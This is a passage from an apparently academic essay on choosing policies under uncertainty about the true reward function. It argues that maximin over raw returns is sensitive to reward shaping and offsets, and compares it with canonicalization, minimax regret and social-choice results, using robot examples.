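Here z is the policy's gain over the reference under the proxy, in standard deviations of the proxy, and χ² measures how much the policy's visits differ from the reference's. M and V affect every policy's score in the same way, so they do not change the ranking. The shared mean removes offsets. The shared standard deviation also gives the candidates a common unit, which a baseline alone does not do.

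The reference policy has z = 0 and χ² = 0 and therefore scores M. Rearranging the formula shows that another policy beats it only if

z / √χ² > √(1 − r²).

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of departure from the reference. It has to exceed 0.44 when r is 0.9, and 0.92 when r is 0.4, which is the r that Liu and colleagues chose for two of their five environments. When the proxy is weakly correlated, few departures from the reference are worth the risk.

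However, adding a potential to the proxy can change which reward functions belong to the set, because the correlation is computed from rewards at individual steps. Suppose the office robot's reference policy is to search half the time and wait half the time when its charge is high, and always to recharge when it is low. With γ = 0.9, searching and waiting each make up 5/13 of the discounted visits, and recharging makes up 3/13. The expected rewards for the three actions are as follows.

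| Reward function | Search | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cans only | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cans only, with a potential of 20 on a high charge | −10 | −1 | 18 |
| Quiet office | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The correlations over the reference policy's visits can be very misleading. The last column shows the result of first putting both reward functions into the value-based canonical form with the same reference policy.

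| Pair | Correlation of rewards | Correlation of canonical forms |
|---|---|---|
| Cans only and its shaped version | −0.87 | 1 |
| Cans only and quiet office | 0.28 | −1 |
| Shaped cans only and quiet office | −0.72 | −1 |

The cans-only function and its shaped version rank all policies the same way but have a strong negative correlation. The cans-only and quiet-office functions have a positive correlation, even though one favors the robot searching more often than the reference and the other favors it searching less often.

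The choice of potential can change which policy the method selects. Shaping the proxy leaves the gain from search-and-recharge unchanged in points but raises the proxy's standard deviation from about 1.7 to 10.7, so the ratio z/√χ² drops from 0.43 to 0.07. With r = 0.95, the threshold is 0.31, so the robot adopts search-and-recharge with the original proxy but keeps the reference policy with the shaped one.

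Liu and colleagues prove that if the true reward belongs to the set, a policy's improvement over the reference is at least as large as their formula predicts. This guarantee can fail even when the proxy has the same optimal policies as the true reward. If the true reward is cans-only and the engineer supplies the shaped version as the proxy, the actual correlation between the two is −0.87, so the true reward is outside the set for every positive r.

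Canonicalizing the proxy first and defining the correlation on canonical forms would solve this problem, but Liu and colleagues adjust only the proxy's mean and standard deviation. They tested their policies in traffic and pandemic simulations, using 1,000 reward functions drawn at each of several correlation levels. Across most of the range, their policies had higher and less variable returns on average than the earlier method. The simulations did not vary the proxy's shaping, so the results do not show how often shaping would matter in practice.

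## Is the sensitivity a decisive objection?

Measuring returns from a baseline stops potentials from affecting maximin, but it also concedes that the raw returns were the wrong numbers to compare. A defender of maximin might not concede this. The case against raw returns runs as follows:

1. Shaping-equivalent reward functions express the same hypothesis.
2. A decision rule should not change its choice when someone rewrites a hypothesis in an equivalent form.
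3. Maximin over raw rewards does change its choice.
4. Therefore, agents should not apply maximin to raw rewards.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion matters less than it seems to.

### Whether shaping changes the hypothesis

Most methods for learning rewards treat the level of a reward function as meaningless. For instance, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains an ensemble of reward models to help collect preference data. It keeps each model's scores near zero so that the variance between models reflects real uncertainty "rather than arbitrary offsets between heads".

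Asking people for rewards directly may not reveal the level either. Regan and Boutilier note that a question about whether a reward exceeds some number can be posed as a *standard gamble*. For example, a person might choose between an outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. The answers show where the outcome lies between the best and the worst, but not whether the worst outcome under one hypothesis is worse than the worst outcome under another.

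The best argument against treating the sensitivity as decisive is that two reward functions can be interchangeable when we optimize one hypothesis but not when we compare several. Suppose each return is a firm's final bank balance in euros, and the firm goes bankrupt if the balance falls below zero. Adding 20,000 to every return under one hypothesis then describes a richer firm, and a cautious manager should take that into account. Money can also give losses under different hypotheses a common unit. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of statistical methods for choosing policies, describes worst-case regret as the most compensation a policymaker may have to pay.

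In other cases, the zero is an arbitrary result of how the reward is encoded. For example, a delivery robot might have an endless task with γ = 0.9, so that one point per step is worth 10 points in total. Its fast policy earns 50 points for deliveries but keeps the floor dirty, while its careful policy earns 30 and keeps the floor clean. Hypothesis 1 subtracts 1 point for each step with a dirty floor, and hypothesis 2 subtracts 4. An engineer whose sensor detects clean floors might instead add points for each step with a clean floor, 1 under hypothesis 1 and 4 under hypothesis 2.

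| Policy | Returns, penalty for dirt | Lowest | Returns, bonus for cleanliness | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40, 10 | 10 | 50, 50 | 50 |
| Careful | 30, 30 | 30 | 40, 70 | 40 |
| Switched off | 0, 0 | 0 | 10, 40 | 10 |

With the penalty, maximin selects the careful policy, and with the bonus it selects the fast one. The bonus adds 10 points to every return under hypothesis 1 and 40 under hypothesis 2, but it provides no new information about how much clean floors matter.

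One way to settle the levels is to use the last row. If the staff agree that a switched-off robot in a clean building is equally good under both hypotheses, we can subtract its return from the others under each hypothesis, which gives zero a meaning the staff can explain. Both encodings then give the returns in the penalty column, and maximin selects the careful policy.

However, the value of doing nothing can differ between hypotheses. Suppose a pipe leaks near some boxes of paper, and the robot loses 5 points if it moves them. The papers are irreplaceable records under one hypothesis and waste under the other. Moving the boxes saves most of the papers.

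| Action | Compared with an undamaged office: records, waste | Lowest | Compared with doing nothing: records, waste | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the boxes | −10, −5 | −10 | 90, −5 | −5 |
| Do nothing | −100, 0 | −100 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Maximin moves the boxes if zero is set at an undamaged office, and leaves them if zero is set at doing nothing. Doing nothing destroys the records under one hypothesis and is harmless under the other, so it is a poor choice for an outcome that should have equal value under both. The undamaged office is more plausible, although someone could reply that an office full of valuable records is better than one full of waste paper. Both zeros have a clear meaning, but using either one still requires a judgement that the outcome is equally good under each hypothesis.

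### Learning a zero from people's judgements

People's judgements can also identify a zero. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let annotators reject every response to a prompt. The reward for a response is then the log-odds of choosing it over rejection. A score of zero means annotators would accept the response as often as reject it, so no free constant remains. The usual method of picking the highest-scoring response can return the least bad of several unacceptable ones. A system that used Rho and Lee's scores to withhold unacceptable responses made 70% fewer of these errors.

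These scores have a definite zero, but different annotators may have different standards. In the earlier ensemble example, model 1 scores responses A and B at 3 and 1, and model 2 scores them at 0 and 1, so the minimum selects B. Suppose these are now Rho and Lee's scores from two groups of annotators, and the second group is stricter by 2 points. Model 2's scores would be 2 and 3 by the first group's standard, so the minimum would select A. We can learn from the data how strict each group is, but not whether the agent should defer to the stricter group. Perhaps it should if that group's members are doctors who know which errors harm patients, but the case for deferring is much weaker if they are just hard to please.

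How developers sample the data can also move this zero. Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the data so that acceptances and rejections are equally common. Suppose each annotator sees one response, and annotators accept 80% of the responses. Training on a balanced sample would lower every score by log 4, or about 1.39. If developers did this only for model 1, the lowest score would be 0 for A and −0.39 for B, so the worst-case choice would switch from B to A.

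### Levels that are unknown

In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, Roberts (2006) distinguishes meaningless information from information that is meaningful but unavailable. If levels are meaningless, shaping-equivalent rewards express the same hypothesis. If levels are meaningful but unknown, the rewards express different hypotheses, but we can't tell which has the right level. In either case, we have no reason to trust the level that happens to be in the code. To defend maximin on raw rewards, one must show both that levels can carry information and that the ones in the code do.

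Rough information about levels may be enough. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that economists had concentrated on two extremes, in which people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. In the grid example, where hypothesis 2 has an unknown offset c, two judgements between these extremes settle the choice:

- Taking route E if hypothesis 2 is right is worse than taking A if hypothesis 1 is right. This means 70 + c < 90, so c is below 20.
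- Taking A if hypothesis 2 is right is better than taking B if hypothesis 1 is right. This means 90 + c > 60, so c is above −30.

Maximin selects A for every c in that range, so nobody needs to know the exact offset.

Observed rewards could provide similar bounds. Huang and colleagues allow an agent to rule out reward functions after observing that a policy earns more or less than some threshold. If route E earns at least 60 and route B at most 110, then c must be between −10 and 15, and maximin selects A. But Regan and Boutilier call the observability of rewards a "convenient fiction", except in settings with simple and objective measures of performance. A shop's takings are one such measure, but an agent uncertain about what people value usually can't observe the true reward.

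### The comparison with scaling

The second premise may rule out too much. If a good rule's choice must stay the same under every rewriting that preserves each hypothesis's ranking of policies, then expected return and minimax regret fail too, because multiplying one hypothesis's rewards by a positive constant can change the choice under either rule.

A result from social choice theory shows how little would be left. Social choice theorists study how a planner should rank outcomes when people have different preferences. In our case, hypotheses take the place of people, and policies take the place of outcomes. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) restates Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for such a planner. Suppose the planner's ranking must stay the same when we change the zero and unit of each person's utility scale separately. Suppose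 also that it respects unanimous preferences, and that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on how good those two are for each person. Then one person's preferences decide every case in which that person is not indifferent.

An agent that met these conditions would follow one hypothesis and use the others only to break ties, if at all. Dropping the last condition allows other rules. For example, we could rescale each hypothesis so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best 1. In the grid example, A then scores 0.75 and 0.8, while E and B each have a lowest score of 0, so maximin selects A whatever the original zeros and units were. But as we saw with STARC, adding a terrible route can change the result.

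The natural reply is to apply the premise only to offsets. Even then, the argument shows that maximin assumes the candidate reward functions share a zero point as well as a unit, while averaging assumes only a shared unit.

We also have more evidence about units than about zeros. Skalse and colleagues showed that noisy comparisons of whole runs can determine the size of the gaps between returns, if the learner has the right model of people's errors, but not the offset. If all the hypotheses describe the same person, one natural unit is the gap at which that person picks the better run about 73% of the time, but no comparison of whole runs supplies a matching zero. If the hypotheses describe different people, the unit is doubtful too, since one person may simply choose more carefully than another.

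It is not possible to ignore units and still keep comparisons of levels, unless the zero is completely fixed. To see why, take two hypotheses and do the following:

1. Halve all returns under hypothesis 2.
2. Add 10 to all returns under both hypotheses.
3. Double all returns under hypothesis 2.
4. Subtract 10 from all returns under both hypotheses.

The returns under hypothesis 1 are back to their original values, but every return under hypothesis 2 is 10 points higher. Each step either rescales the returns under one hypothesis or shifts the returns under both by the same amount. If no such step changes a rule's choice, then shifting the returns under each hypothesis by a different amount can't change it either. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove the general result that a common zero with separate units gives the planner no more usable information than separate zeros and separate units.

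The way out is to fix the zero point of the returns so strictly that even adding the same constant to all of them can change the choice. If all returns are positive, an agent could multiply each policy's returns together and pick the policy with the highest product. Rescaling one hypothesis multiplies every product by the same number, so the choice stays the same. In the grid example this rule selects A, with a product of 8,100 against 7,000 for E and 5,700 for B, but if c exceeds 110, it selects E. The rule is therefore unaffected by rescaling but sensitive to shifts, while expected return is the opposite.

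A defender of maximin might also object that a careless rewriting is no argument against the rule, because we should never rewrite one hypothesis on its own. If one weather forecast is in Celsius and another in kelvins, picking the town with the highest minimum temperature across the two makes sense only after we convert them to the same scale. This is a fair point about maximin in general, but it does not help with raw rewards. We know how to convert Celsius to kelvins, whereas two reward functions learned separately may come with no conversion at all.

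In *On Weights and Measures*, Sen (1977) treats conditions like the second premise as constraints that make some kinds of information "inadmissible". So the premise is reasonable when an offset carries no information, but not when it records something like a bank balance.

### What each rule needs to compare

*Level comparability* is the assumption that we can say whether a return under one hypothesis is higher or lower than a return under another. *Unit comparability* is the assumption that we can compare gains and losses across hypotheses, such as a loss of 10 points under one and 5 under another. Neither assumption implies the other. The table shows the consequences d'Aspremont and Gevers found for each.

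| Changes to utilities that must not affect the ranking | What remains comparable across people | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Separate zeros and separate units | nothing | one person decides |
| Separate zeros, a shared change of unit | gains and losses | highest sum |
| Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | levels | leximin |
| The same change of zero and unit for everyone | levels, gains and losses | highest sum, leximin and possibly others |

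All these results assume that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the utilities in those two outcomes, and that an outcome ranks higher if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The results for the sum and leximin also assume that the ranking treats people equally. *Leximin* extends maximin by breaking ties, comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

The leximin result needs two more assumptions. One rules out the opposite rule, which favours the best-off. The other says that people who are indifferent between all the outcomes should not affect the ranking. Plain maximin violates the second assumption. If one hypothesis gives every policy a return of −50 and all other returns are higher, maximin ranks the policies equally, while leximin goes on to compare them under the other hypotheses. But leximin is still sensitive to offsets. With c = 25 in the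 grid example, it selects E, as maximin does.

Separate potentials correspond to the second row of the table, where the zeros can vary separately but the unit is shared. The result for the sum adapts Milnor's argument for equal weights. According to Roberts, dropping the requirement of equal treatment allows weighted sums. The weights can then be the probabilities of the hypotheses, in which case the weighted sum is the expected return.

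Minimax regret is also unaffected by where each reward function's zero is set, yet it isn't a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't cover it because its ranking of two policies can depend on a third policy. The theorem likewise doesn't cover maximin with a fixed reference policy, since that ranking depends on the reference policy's returns.

One advantage of maximin is that it uses only the order of the returns. Suppose policy E returns 100 and 70 under the two candidate reward functions, and policy X returns 85 and 84. Maximin selects X. Equal-weight averaging selects E, because E averages 85 and X averages 84.5. Minimax regret also selects E, because E's largest regret is 14 and X's is 15. Taking the square root of every return preserves the order of the returns, so maximin still selects X, but the other two rules switch from E to X.

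This advantage matters little for reward hypotheses. Returns are averages over random runs, and taking square roots can change how a single hypothesis ranks two random mixtures of policies. An agent that handles chance by expected return therefore already needs differences in return to be meaningful within each hypothesis. d'Aspremont and Gevers also dispute that leximin is preferable because it needs less information. They argue that once a planner can compare people at all, leximin does not really need less information, and the natural assumption is that both levels and gains are comparable.

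Even if the candidate reward functions share a zero and a unit, an agent may not be able to tell when to be cautious. Roberts points out that if only the relative positions of utilities matter, a planner can't tell whether everyone is destitute or rich. Suppose an agent under this restriction treats returns of 10 and 10 as equally good as 8 and 14. Doubling every return and subtracting 10 leaves the first pair unchanged and turns the second into 6 and 18, so the agent must treat these as equally good too. It must therefore be as willing to risk losing 4 to gain 8 as it is to risk losing 2 to gain 4. A designer who wants extra caution only when a loss would be ruinous needs a fixed standard of what counts as ruinous.

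Such a standard can be useful without a full scale. *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route* studies a planner who knows how each person ranks the outcomes and which outcomes fall above or below a zero line, and finds some limited ways around Arrow's theorem. A robot with this information could, for instance, favour policies that are acceptable under more hypotheses, without deciding whether 90 points under one hypothesis is better than 80 under another.

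The social-choice case for maximin also relies on fairness, which does not apply to reward hypotheses. A planner may favour the worst-off because several people live with the result at once, and it seems unfair to make the poorest person poorer. Reward hypotheses are rival accounts of what matters, and at most one of them is right. A low return under a hypothesis is a reason for caution only if the result would be bad if that hypothesis were true. If the return is low because an engineer used penalties instead of bonuses, neither fairness nor caution is a reason to prioritise the hypothesis.

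### How much protection the limits on offsets give

The third premise is a mathematical fact, so a defender of maximin can only argue that the effect is small. Maximin selects a weakly Pareto-efficient policy whatever the offsets are, and that policy's worst-case value under the original rewards is at most δ below the maximum, where δ is the largest difference between the offsets.

Neither limit helps much when the offsets are unknown. Suppose c in the grid example is equally likely to be anywhere between −100 and 100. An agent that doesn't randomize then selects A with probability 25%, B with 35% and E with 40%. All three routes are efficient, so the first limit rules out none of them. The largest possible δ is 100, which is more than the original worst-case return of any route.

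The efficiency limit also weakens as the number of hypotheses grows. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, and every policy's return under each is an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution. A given policy then has a 1/1,024 chance of beating another under all ten. If the agent can't randomize, an average of at least 90 out of 100 such policies are therefore weakly efficient. Real policies have correlated returns, so the proportion could be much lower, but a long list of conflicting hypotheses will usually leave many policies among which the offsets can determine the choice.

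The bound on the loss is more useful when designers know where the rewards came from. If they can show that the offsets differ by at most 2 points, and a loss of 2 points is trivial, they can use the raw returns with little risk. They still have to show that the unshaped levels were comparable.

### Whether to give up worst-case rules

The argument supports only the conclusion that agents should not apply maximin to returns whose zeros are arbitrary. It does not rule out minimax regret, for which the zeros don't matter, or maximin when the zeros have a suitable shared meaning, as in the bankruptcy case.

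*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that a worst-case method for language models can avoid the problem. For each prompt x, it considers a set of reward functions around a learned one. Under a reward function s, the regret of a policy π compared with another policy β is

Σ_y [β(y|x) − π(y|x)] s(x, y),

where the sum covers the possible responses y. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes nothing, because the probabilities of the responses add up to 1 under both policies. The method takes the worst case for each prompt separately and averages the results. Taking separate worst cases therefore does not bring back the per-prompt constants that cause trouble for the minimum.

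A critic who wants to reject all worst-case rules needs a further premise, such as the condition that the ranking of two policies may depend only on their own returns. As we saw, that condition leads to weighted sums when the offsets are separate and the unit is shared. It is much less compelling here than the requirement to ignore potentials. It has some appeal, since it seems odd for the choice between E and A to depend on a route the robot will not take. But if the levels are arbitrary, the returns of E and A do not show how good either route is in absolute terms, and it is reasonable to use a third policy as the missing standard.

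Weighted sums also require a choice. In the grid example, expected return needs a weight for hypothesis 1 and maximin needs a value for c, though a rough number is enough for either. Ordinary demonstrations and comparisons can provide evidence about the probabilities of the hypotheses but can't reveal c, so expected return has an advantage when such evidence is available. Without it, an arbitrary weight is not much better than an arbitrary zero.

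A critic can make a similar complaint about canonicalization, which removes the potentials but still allows the choice of baseline to lead the agent to any of the three routes. The complaint is a valid objection to the claim that canonicalization discovers the true levels of the hypotheses. Subtracting a random policy's return, for example, shows only how well the agent does compared with acting at random.

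However, moving the arbitrary choice can still be worthwhile. Each hypothesis may have its own unnoticed offset in the raw rewards, whereas a baseline is one choice that applies to every hypothesis and that designers can give reasons for. If they subtract the return of the policy already in use, for example, maximin picks the policy with the largest improvement that holds under every hypothesis. That is a sensible aim when the current policy is acceptable and people would object to losing what they have, but not when the current policy may be causing serious harm, as doing nothing does in the leaking office.

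Two teams can then disagree about the leaking office for a good reason. Only one of them thinks that letting the papers get wet is a neutral outcome, so they can ask the owner what the papers are. The two engineers with the delivery robot agree about how much clean floors matter under each hypothesis, but using raw rewards gives one a fast robot and the other a careful one. They would get the same robot if they used minimax regret or any suitable shared baseline.
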